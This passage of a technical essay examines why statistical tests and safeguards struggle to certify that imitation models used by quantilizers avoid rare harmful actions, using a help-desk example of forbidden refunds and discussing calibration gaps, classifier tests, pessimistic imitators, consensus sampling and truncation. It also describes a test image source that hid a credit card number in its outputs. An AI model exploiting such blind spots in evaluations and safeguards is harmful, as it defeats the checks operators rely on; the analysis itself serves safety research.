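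A tester can also let the model score itself. Average −ln p̂(a) over the model's own samples, which gives its entropy, and then over human actions, which gives its log loss. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. A perfect model always is, so the unknown entropy of human behaviour no longer matters. For any model, the gap is

H(p̂) − log loss = Σ [p̂(a) − p(a)] [−ln p̂(a)].

The gap is positive if the model gives too much probability to actions to which it assigns low probability. In case one, with all the excess on a single action, the gap is 0.001 × (6.9 − 2), or 0.0049 nats, about five times the increase in log loss. About 660,000 human actions are enough to detect it at two standard errors, compared with 16 million for average log loss with a known entropy.

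However, the gap is a single number, so errors can cancel. If the model also gives the routine human choice a probability of 63.1 percent instead of 63 percent, and takes the difference from unusual choices, the gap nearly disappears. The method also works poorly on long texts. If the texts in A are as varied as human replies of 1,000 tokens, the gap is about 0.007 nats per reply, while the log loss of single replies has a standard deviation of about 63 nats. Detecting the gap would take more than 300 million human replies.

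Real language models have much larger gaps. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that the entropy per word rises as GPT-2 and an older network generate longer texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and code, using 5,000 examples per data set and up to 1,024 tokens per sample. The models' entropy was well above their log loss, and the gap grew with text length.

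Larger models hardly did better on the two kinds of prose. The gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, compared with −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple theory of derailment, in which a generator derails permanently once it produces a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the token of rank i is proportional to 1/i^z, the share of these tokens in m training tokens falls as m^(1/z − 1). For prose z is close to 1, so the share hardly falls. For their code data z is 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three data sets are too few to confirm the theory.

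These gaps are direct evidence, from real text rather than an artificial language, that trained models put excess probability on text to which they assign low probability. Much of that excess presumably falls on the incoherent text that follows a derailment, which a sensible utility function would rank low. The gap also makes small errors harder to find. A gap of 0.1 nats per token would amount to 100 nats over 1,000 tokens, and nobody would notice another 0.007 nats.

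A calibrated model can still put too much probability on A, because calibration only makes two averages equal, the model's entropy and its log loss. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, both reduce entropy but raise log loss. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. They also prove that a model can be calibrated without raising its log loss, by making tokens less likely if they lead to high-entropy continuations. They call their procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

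### Embeddings and clusters

Researchers who evaluate generated images and text often report precision, the share of model samples that resemble human data, and recall, the share of human data that the model could have produced. With the true probabilities, the contaminated model in case one would have a precision of 99.9 percent and a recall of 100 percent. Without them, researchers usually convert each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and count a model sample as resembling human data if its embedding is close enough to that of a human sample. If a reply that grants a forbidden refund differs by only a few words from one that grants a permitted refund, their embeddings are close together and the measured precision is 100 percent.

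MAUVE, a widely used score for generated text, groups the embeddings of human and model texts into clusters and compares how often each source falls into each cluster. A score of 1 means the two sets of frequencies match. Franca and Tong computed it from 1,024 texts per source. A set that small contains one text from A on average, and none 36 percent of the time. If that text falls into a cluster with 1 percent of human replies, it raises the expected count there from 10 to 11, while the count varies by about 3 by chance.

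More samples would reduce the noise but would not separate A from the rest of its cluster. The cluster's probability is 1.099 percent under the model and 1 percent under the human distribution. The reverse KL between the two histograms is therefore 0.00005 nats, although it is infinite between the full distributions. Franca and Tong note that an f-divergence between summaries of two distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions, so a small distance between embeddings is no evidence that the true distance is small.

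The embedding also matters more than the score. Franca and Tong found that MAUVE and three other distances ranked models in nearly the same order when they used the same embedding, but changing the embedding moved one model from second to ninth. They propose a measure that doesn't use embeddings. It fits one compression program to human text and another to model text, then compares how well each compresses the other kind of text. Each program predicts a bit from the 20 bits before it, or about two and a half characters. That is enough context to reject the untrained generators, but not to detect a refund that the company forbids.

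### Classifiers

A classifier can learn for itself which features distinguish samples from two distributions. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label each sample by its source, train a classifier on some of the samples, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than 50 percent on average.

In case one, the best possible classifier attributes everything in A to the model and everything else to people. It is right about every human sample and one model sample in 1,000, so its accuracy is 50.05 percent. In general, the best accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive a formula for the power of their test. It implies that the test needs 10.8 million test examples, half of them human, to have a 95 percent chance of distinguishing 50.05 percent accuracy from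 guessing, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Their tests on text used at most 394 examples and succeeded because they distinguished categories of research papers, which differ a great deal. With 394 examples, the formula gives a 5.2 percent chance of detecting the contamination, almost the same as the false-alarm rate.

Accuracy doesn't measure the classifier's confidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's probabilities in a test that approximates a likelihood-ratio test and asymptotically loses no information. The gain can be very large here. Suppose the classifier is sure about the samples in A and undecided about the rest. With 9,200 samples from each source, the tester has a 95 percent chance of finding at least five in A, all from the model. If the sources were the same, the chance that five samples in A all came from the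 model would be 1 in 32.

An ideal classifier would even supply the missing human probability. If it gives a sample a probability f of coming from the model, then

p̂(a)/p(a) = f/(1 − f).

For A in case two, f is 99 percent and the ratio is 101.

But the classifier has to learn this from examples, and developers usually train it on log loss. Recognizing A lowers its expected log loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6928 nats, so the training signal for doing so is weak. Among 100,000 model samples, about 100 come from A. A good classifier may well learn to recognize them if they all grant the same forbidden refund, but not if each is wrong in its own way, because then they share no pattern.

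### What N human actions can certify

Neural networks can also estimate a KL divergence directly. One popular method uses the fact that, for any bounded function f,

KL(p̂‖p) ≥ Σ p̂(a) f(a) − ln Σ p(a) exp f(a),

and trains a network to find an f that makes the right side large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that extremely rare human actions can dominate the last sum, and a sample of human actions will not contain them. They then prove a limit for every method, including methods that know p̂ exactly and take only p from N samples. A method that guarantees a lower bound on KL(p̂‖p), whatever the two distributions are, can't reliably report more than ln N.

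1. Change the human distribution slightly, so that people follow the model once in N choices and otherwise behave as before.
2. The changed distribution gives every action at least 1/N times its model probability, so the KL divergence of the model from it is at most ln N.
3. With a probability of at least one quarter, N actions from the changed distribution include none that follow the model. They are then distributed exactly like N actions from the original one.
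4. A method that rarely overstates the divergence must report at most ln N for the changed distribution. It must therefore usually report at most ln N for the original distribution too, even if the true divergence is infinite.

With a million human actions the limit is 13.8 nats, but the same argument gives a much lower limit for the contaminated model. Suppose people act in A once in a million choices instead of never. The reverse KL is then only 0.0059 nats, yet a million actions will contain none from A 37 percent of the time. No guaranteed lower bound can therefore reliably exceed 0.0059 nats in case one, where the true value is infinite.

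A designer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound, but samples can't provide one for reverse KL. People might behave exactly like the model, except that they never take some set of actions to which it gives a total probability of one in a billion. The reverse KL is then infinite. But even if people matched the model perfectly, a million of their actions would include none from that set 99.9 percent of the time, so a sample of that size would rarely distinguish the two cases. The same example rules out an upper bound on max-divergence. McAllester and Stratos note that their own limit might not apply if one assumes something about the distributions, but such assumptions would have to cover the actions that are missing from the data.

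The hockey-stick divergence is easier to work with, because for any set S it is at least p̂(S) − γp(S). The tester can estimate both probabilities by counting the samples that fall in S, but someone must first choose S.

### A test that uses the quantilizer's own ranking

In every context, a quantilizer's utility function defines a set of actions, the top quantile. A four-step test measures how often people take actions from that set.

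1. Fix the utility function and α before looking at the human actions.
2. In each test context, draw many samples from the model and find the utility that a fraction α of them exceed.
3. Compute the utility of the action that a person took in that context, and record whether it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the share of human actions above their thresholds with α.

If the model is right, each human action exceeds its threshold with probability α, whatever the context, so the tester can add up results from different contexts. With α = 0.001, about three of 3,000 human actions should exceed their thresholds. If none do, the tester can reject the model at 95 percent confidence. In general, this takes about 3/α human actions, as it does for any set that the tester names in advance and to which the model gives probability α.

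The result also gives a lower bound on the quantilizer's average KL divergence from the human distribution. The quantilizer always chooses actions above the threshold, so if h is the share of human actions above it, the divergence is at least ln(1/h). With a correct model, h is 0.001 and the bound is 6.9 nats. In case two, h is about 0.00001 and the bound is 11.5 nats, which matches the value calculated earlier.

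### Ranks instead of thresholds

*A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (Saad, Freer and colleagues, 2019) proposes what seems to be the most similar published test, designed for complicated objects whose probabilities are hard to compute. The tester chooses an ordering of all outcomes, draws m samples from the model for each observation, and ranks the observation among them, breaking ties at random. If the model is right, all m + 1 ranks are exactly equally likely whatever the model's distribution, so results from different contexts can be combined.

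A tester who ranks actions by utility doesn't need an exact threshold. If the model is right, a human action has a probability of exactly one in 1,000 of ranking first in a group with 999 model samples. In case one this probability falls to 0.37 in 1,000 rather than to zero, because 37 percent of batches of 999 model samples contain nothing from A. Larger batches bring it closer to zero. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of human actions needed for a 95 percent chance of detection, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

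| Model samples per context | Human action must rank in | Chance, correct model | Chance, case one | Human actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | top 1 | 0.1% | 0.037% | 19,000 |
| 9,999 | top 10 | 0.1% | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| 99,999 | top 100 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 5,000 |

The first row takes 19 million model samples in total and the last takes 500 million, so the tester can use fewer human actions by drawing more model samples. With one model sample per context, the model's sample outranks the human action 50.05 percent of the time, and the test needs about 11 million human actions, about as many as the test of classifier accuracy. In one experiment by Saad and colleagues, their test similarly detected nothing with one sample per observation and did best with 30, the largest number they tried.

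They also emphasize that the test's power depends heavily on how the outcomes are ordered. The test is most powerful when the outcomes the model overestimates are at one end and those it underestimates are at the other. A utility function that ranks A first comes close to this order at the end that matters for a quantilizer. If the utility function ranked A in the middle, the test would miss the error, but the quantilizer wouldn't select those actions either.

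### Calibration at the top

The threshold test is a calibration check. Forecasters often compute the probability that their forecast gave to an outcome no larger than the one that occurred, which should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold test computes this probability for the utility of human actions and looks only at values above 1 − α. The ratio h/α is what Allen and colleagues call an occurrence ratio, except that their thresholds are fixed values of the outcome, while the thresholds here vary with the context.

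One possible improvement uses Allen and colleagues' other condition, which concerns how far outcomes exceed a threshold. Of the human actions in the top thousandth, a tenth should be in the top ten-thousandth. Suppose A fills only the highest tenth of that top thousandth. People then exceed the threshold 0.09 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, a difference that is very hard to detect. But they never reach the top ten-thousandth, and 30,000 human actions are enough to detect that.

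The next table gives the number of human actions needed at α = 0.001 if people never act in A and the thresholds are exact. In the middle column, actions in A are mixed with human actions throughout the top quantile. In the last column, A ranks above everything else, and the tester uses a quantile just large enough to contain A.

| Share of the quantilizer's output in A | A mixed with human actions | A ranked highest |
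|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1% | 108 million | 300,000 |

The tester doesn't know the right quantile in advance, but can try several and correct for the number tried, which adds little. The middle column shows a more serious limitation. A designer who will accept at most 1 percent of output from A can't practically confirm this with the test if A is scattered among good human actions.

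*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines utility and samples in another way. It treats all forecasts outside a high-utility region as a single point and compares the two distributions only within that region. Selecting a forecasting model by the resulting score gave the best model in 16 of 20 trials for an investment task and in all 20 for a capacity-planning task, while selecting by the CRPS never did. However, the score is a squared distance, so an excess of δ on one action adds an amount proportional to δ², as with the Brier score. For a quantilizer, it would make more sense to keep the focus on high utility but count samples instead.

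### What the test can miss

A learned utility function must be trained on data that isn't used in the test, since it might give unusually high scores to human actions it has already seen. This would raise h and hide an excess.

The same utility function must also apply to people and to the model. A program that predicts customer satisfaction from the text of a reply can score both. Customers' reported satisfaction won't work because it is available only for replies that employees sent. The human actions must come from the people the designer wants to imitate. If the designer prompts the model to act as an exceptionally good employee, ordinary employees will exceed the threshold less often than α even if the model is perfect.

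The test counts how often people reach the top quantile, but doesn't check which actions they take there. Suppose half of the quantile is forbidden refunds, and the other half is excellent human replies to which the model assigns half their true probability. People then exceed the threshold exactly 0.1 percent of the time, so the model passes at any sample size, even though half of the quantilizer's output is forbidden refunds. As in other calibration checks, errors can also cancel between contexts.

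A tester can look for such cases by comparing the model's samples with human actions in the top quantile. A classifier restricted to that quantile would have a much easier task, because A makes up half of the model's samples there instead of one in 1,000. Its best possible accuracy in this example is 75 percent. But only one human action in 1,000 falls in the quantile, so collecting 100 human examples still requires about 100,000 human actions.

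## Imitation models built to err only downwards

Even the best tests for overestimates need thousands of human actions, and they can miss excess probability on good actions. A designer could instead build a model that is unlikely to overestimate any probability. Its remaining errors would be underestimates, which are easier to find because people keep taking the actions it underestimates.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe such a model, the pessimistic imitator. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how a person, the demonstrator, chooses actions. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates whenever the demonstrator acts. Every step then follows the same procedure:

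1. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least τ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. (The paper calls this cut-off α, which here means the quantile.)
2. Give each action a the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it, p_low(a).
3. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the leftover probability u, ask the demonstrator to choose.

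Suppose there are three hypotheses about the help desk, and τ is 0.001.

| | Weight | Routine reply | Unusual reply | Forbidden refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 0.90 | 63% | 37% | 0 |
| More routine | 0.09 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Some refunds | 0.01 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 63.6% | 36.3% | 0.1% |
| Lowest probability | | 60% | 30% | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average. If the usual mix is the true one, this imitator has an excess mass of 0.001, and a quantilizer with α = 0.001 that ranks refunds first grants a refund every time. The pessimistic imitator never grants a refund itself and asks an employee in 10 percent of conversations.

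The answers gradually resolve the disagreement. After 100 answers in the usual proportions, the weight of "some refunds" is about two in ten million, so the imitator drops that hypothesis and asks in only 7 percent of conversations. It needs about 310 more answers to drop "more routine", which takes roughly 4,400 conversations at that rate.

The imitator's underestimates are easy to detect. It gives unusual replies a probability of 30 percent, but people write them 37 percent of the time, and this difference reaches two standard errors after about 190 human actions. The designer can calculate the total shortfall without human data, because if every error is an underestimate, the errors add up to u.

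Yet held-out log-likelihood strongly favors the ordinary imitator. If the usual mix is true, the weighted average has an expected log loss 0.0011 nats above the minimum. The excess is 0.108 nats for the lowest probabilities, about 100 times as much.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main guarantee is that the true hypothesis probably never leaves the kept set. If its prior weight is W, it stays there forever with a probability of at least

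1 − τ/W.

The argument uses the probability that the weighted average gave to the demonstrator's actions so far, divided by the probability that the true hypothesis gave them. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value is never above its current value, so the chance that it ever reaches x is at most 1/x. The true hypothesis has a weight of W divided by the ratio, and it can drop out only if that weight falls below τ, which requires a ratio above W/τ.

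In the example, the usual mix has a starting weight of 0.9, so if it is true, the chance that it ever drops out of the kept set is at most 0.11 percent. If "some refunds" is true, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. As long as the truth stays in the kept set, p_low(a) is at most p(a) for every action, because p_low(a) is the minimum over that set.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the requests for help. If there are K possible actions and u_t is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of u_t³ over an infinite lifetime is at most

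(K/τ³)(24/W + 12).

Requests must therefore become rarer, but they don't have to stop. If u_t fell as t^(−0.4), the sum would be finite, and the imitator would still make about 6,600 requests in its first million steps.

When the demonstrator's choices are included, the total probability of an action is at most p_low(a) + u·p(a), and so at most (1 + u) times its human probability p(a). These factors of (1 + u) multiply over time. The resulting bound on the KL divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour grows as t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step goes to zero.

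The bound on the sum of cubes has enormous constants and is far too loose to predict the number of requests, at least in a small problem where the truth is among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses and τ = 10⁻¹⁴. If the hypotheses have equal prior weights, the bound is about 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked only about 487 times per run on average, or for about 4 percent of the recommendations that clients needed.

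### Limits relative to people

An optimizer that stays close to an ordinary imitator can end up far from the people being imitated. Cohen and colleagues proved in their later paper on KL constraints that the pessimistic imitator prevents this. If the true model is in the kept set, every policy Q within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrator. Since p_low(a) ≤ p(a), log(Q(a)/p_low(a)) is at least log(Q(a)/p(a)) for every action a, and the same inequality holds for their averages under Q, which are the two KL divergences.

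The same inequality restores the quantilizer's guarantee. Treat "ask" as one more possible outcome and rank it last. Then

Q(a) ≤ p_low(a)/α ≤ p(a)/α,

and the expected cost of the actions that the quantilizer chooses itself is at most 1/α times the average cost of human actions. The quantilizer only has to ask if the probabilities p_low add up to less than α. At α = 0.001 it could act alone even where the imitator would ask 99.8 percent of the time.

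A KL-limited optimizer has less freedom, because there may be no complete policy close to p_low. If p_low is zero for every action, every policy has infinite divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, preferably by asking for help. They suggest giving interrupted sequences a utility of zero, which encourages the optimizer to act when the KL limit allows.

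Pessimism also worsens performance. If one kept hypothesis rules out an unusual but excellent reply, the quantilizer can't choose it, even if every other hypothesis allows it.

### Where the premises fail

All of this requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that if the best available approximation rarely produces a bad event, the imitator plausibly rarely produces it too, but they have no theorem for this case.

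The cut-off τ is also hard to choose, because it should be a few orders of magnitude below W, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and we don't know which hypothesis is true. If τ is set this way, the bound on requests grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/W. Starting with a long run of human actions can help by raising the true hypothesis's weight, provided that the other hypotheses' predictions differ from its predictions early on.

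The method is intractable, so Cohen and colleagues consider an ensemble of separately trained models as a possible substitute for the kept set. They hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may miss hypotheses that deserve substantial weight.

Another problem with neural networks is that softmax keeps even the minimum probability over an ensemble above zero. If ten models assign probabilities between 0.0005 and 0.002 to a forbidden refund, the minimum is 0.0005, which is enough for a quantilizer with α = 0.001 to issue the refund half the time. An ensemble removes errors that differ between models, but not errors that all of them make because they lack the same information.

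### Sampling where several models agree

No tractable version of the pessimistic imitator seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes the closest algorithm, which combines several models when some may be unsafe. In its strictest form, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that output, divided by the average across models. Otherwise it abstains. The average is also the probability of drawing the output, so it cancels, and each output appears with exactly the lowest probability any model gives it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, except that the algorithm abstains where the imitator would ask.

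The general version averages the lowest few probabilities and allows several tries. Its chance of producing an unsafe output is at most the number of tries times the average risk of the *s* safest models, where the user chooses *s*. Nobody has to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe.

The idea extends *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which splits the training data into two parts so that each copyrighted work is in only one, trains a model on each part, and combines the models. The combined model then can't reproduce a work that only one of them has memorized. In the same way, training on separate data could suppress probabilities that only one model accidentally overestimates.

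Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested their algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were the same ordinary image model, and the third hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts when allowed one try and on none when allowed four. The two ordinary sources agreed perfectly because they were the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how often separately trained models would agree.

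The models in an ensemble may hardly agree at all on long texts. Suppose the lowest probabilities they give to each possible next token always add up to 99 percent. A version of the method that works token by token would finish a 1,000-token reply without abstaining about once in 23,000 attempts. Comparing whole replies loses less probability, but Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that the overlap between language models may still be exponentially small in the length of the output. They expect more overlap on short or tightly specified answers.

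One way to avoid frequent abstention is to weaken the safeguard. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. After a fixed number of rejections, it returns one of the rejected candidates. The paper's risk bound assumes that the chance of this is negligible. But if the algorithm accepts one candidate in 23,000 and allows 100 tries, it returns a rejected candidate 99.6 percent of the time.

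### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation lowers probabilities with much less computation. At each step, the generator sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats this as undoing smoothing. It models a language model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. This mixture has the same form as the contaminated model, but it describes single tokens and spreads the excess probability almost evenly.

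Under this assumption, a token that people never write has a probability of at most about the nearly uniform part's weight divided by the vocabulary size. With a weight of 20 percent and 50,000 tokens, that is 0.000004. Any token above this threshold must be one that people sometimes write, so removing every token below it eliminates all of the excess. Hewitt and colleagues add a second threshold that falls as entropy rises, because many unlikely tokens are reasonable after a word like "The". Their method removes a token only if its probability is below both thresholds.

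A common alternative, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a level such as 95 percent. After "Donald", a version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96 percent, so top-p at that level removes every other next token. In 294 comparisons of long documents, human judges preferred the two-threshold method 53 percent of the time and top-p 40 percent.

Truncation should work well against stray tokens. If 30,000 tokens that people would never write share a probability of 0.0001, each has about three in a billion, far below any practical threshold. Removing them keeps them from derailing the text that follows. But a forbidden refund can begin with an ordinary word, such as "approved" where staff always write "declined". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, truncation at 0.0009, a typical threshold in the experiments, keeps it, and the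 text after it may be perfectly fluent. The assumption of nearly uniform smoothing leaves out this kind of error.

Truncation also removes things that people write. Hewitt and colleagues note that no cut-off is guaranteed to keep everything people might say, and that their method may stop a model from mentioning names and topics that are already rare.

### One human action in the removed region

If a human writes even one token to which the truncated model assigns zero probability, the model's log loss is infinite. Suppose one in 10,000 tokens that people write is of this kind. A test set of 100 replies with 1,000 tokens each then has a 99.995 percent chance of containing at least one. The untruncated model's loss remains finite, so a developer who selects models by held-out log-likelihood will keep the untruncated model, despite its excess probability mass.

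The same happens if the developer removes exactly the right set. In case two, a copy of the model without A typically leads the original by about 100 nats when a person first acts in A, and then the copy's loss becomes infinite. The original therefore scores better on the test, although the copy is the safer base for a quantilizer. The copy keeps its lead only in case one.

The test is statistically correct, because the forward KL from people to the truncated model is infinite. But forward KL is the wrong quantity for choosing a quantilizer's base distribution.

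Developers can avoid the conflict by selecting the full model on log loss and truncating it afterwards, but they then can't use log loss to choose the truncation threshold. Hewitt and colleagues chose theirs using MAUVE, a cluster-based score that hardly responds to a small excess.

### An oracle for invalid outputs

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) changes both the score and the data. It caps the log loss, partly so that a model may give zero probability to an outlier if this greatly improves its predictions elsewhere. With a cap of 20 nats and all of A's probability on one action, removing A in case two adds 0.00013 nats per choice to the loss and subtracts 0.0010, so the safer model scores better. If people took the action as often as the original model predicts, removing it would add 0.013 nats, and the original would score better.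 For whole replies the cap would have to be far higher, because an ordinary 1,000-token reply can have a log loss of 2,000 nats.

Their learner also has an oracle that can report whether any output is invalid. For mathematical formulas, the oracle could be a program that checks whether they compile. The learner finds the model with the lowest capped loss on human examples, samples from it, and sends the samples to the oracle. It then repeats the search among models that give zero probability to every invalid example found so far.

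Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the learner must return a model from its original family, the number of questions may grow exponentially with the dimension of the problem. To avoid this, they stop after a set number of rounds and pick one of the candidate models at random. The final generator returns that model's sample only if a later candidate could also have produced it, and otherwise returns a known valid output. The number of questions is then polynomial, but still large. With a cap of 20 nats, an allowed loss of 0.1 nats above the best valid model and an invalid share of 0.00001, it is about four billion times the logarithm of the number of candidate models, up to a constant factor.

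Checking a finished model takes much less work, since the oracle can examine the model's own samples. If 300,000 samples contain nothing invalid, the invalid share is below 0.00001 with 95 percent confidence. A designer can also check the quantilizer's outputs directly. If 300 of them contain nothing invalid, the invalid share is below 1 percent with the same confidence.

However, the oracle must be able to detect the harm in question. Hanneke and colleagues assume that people never produce invalid outputs, but outputs that people never produce may still count as valid. A compiler can't detect a forbidden refund, and a reviewer who knows the refund policy will still miss a harm that nobody has thought of.
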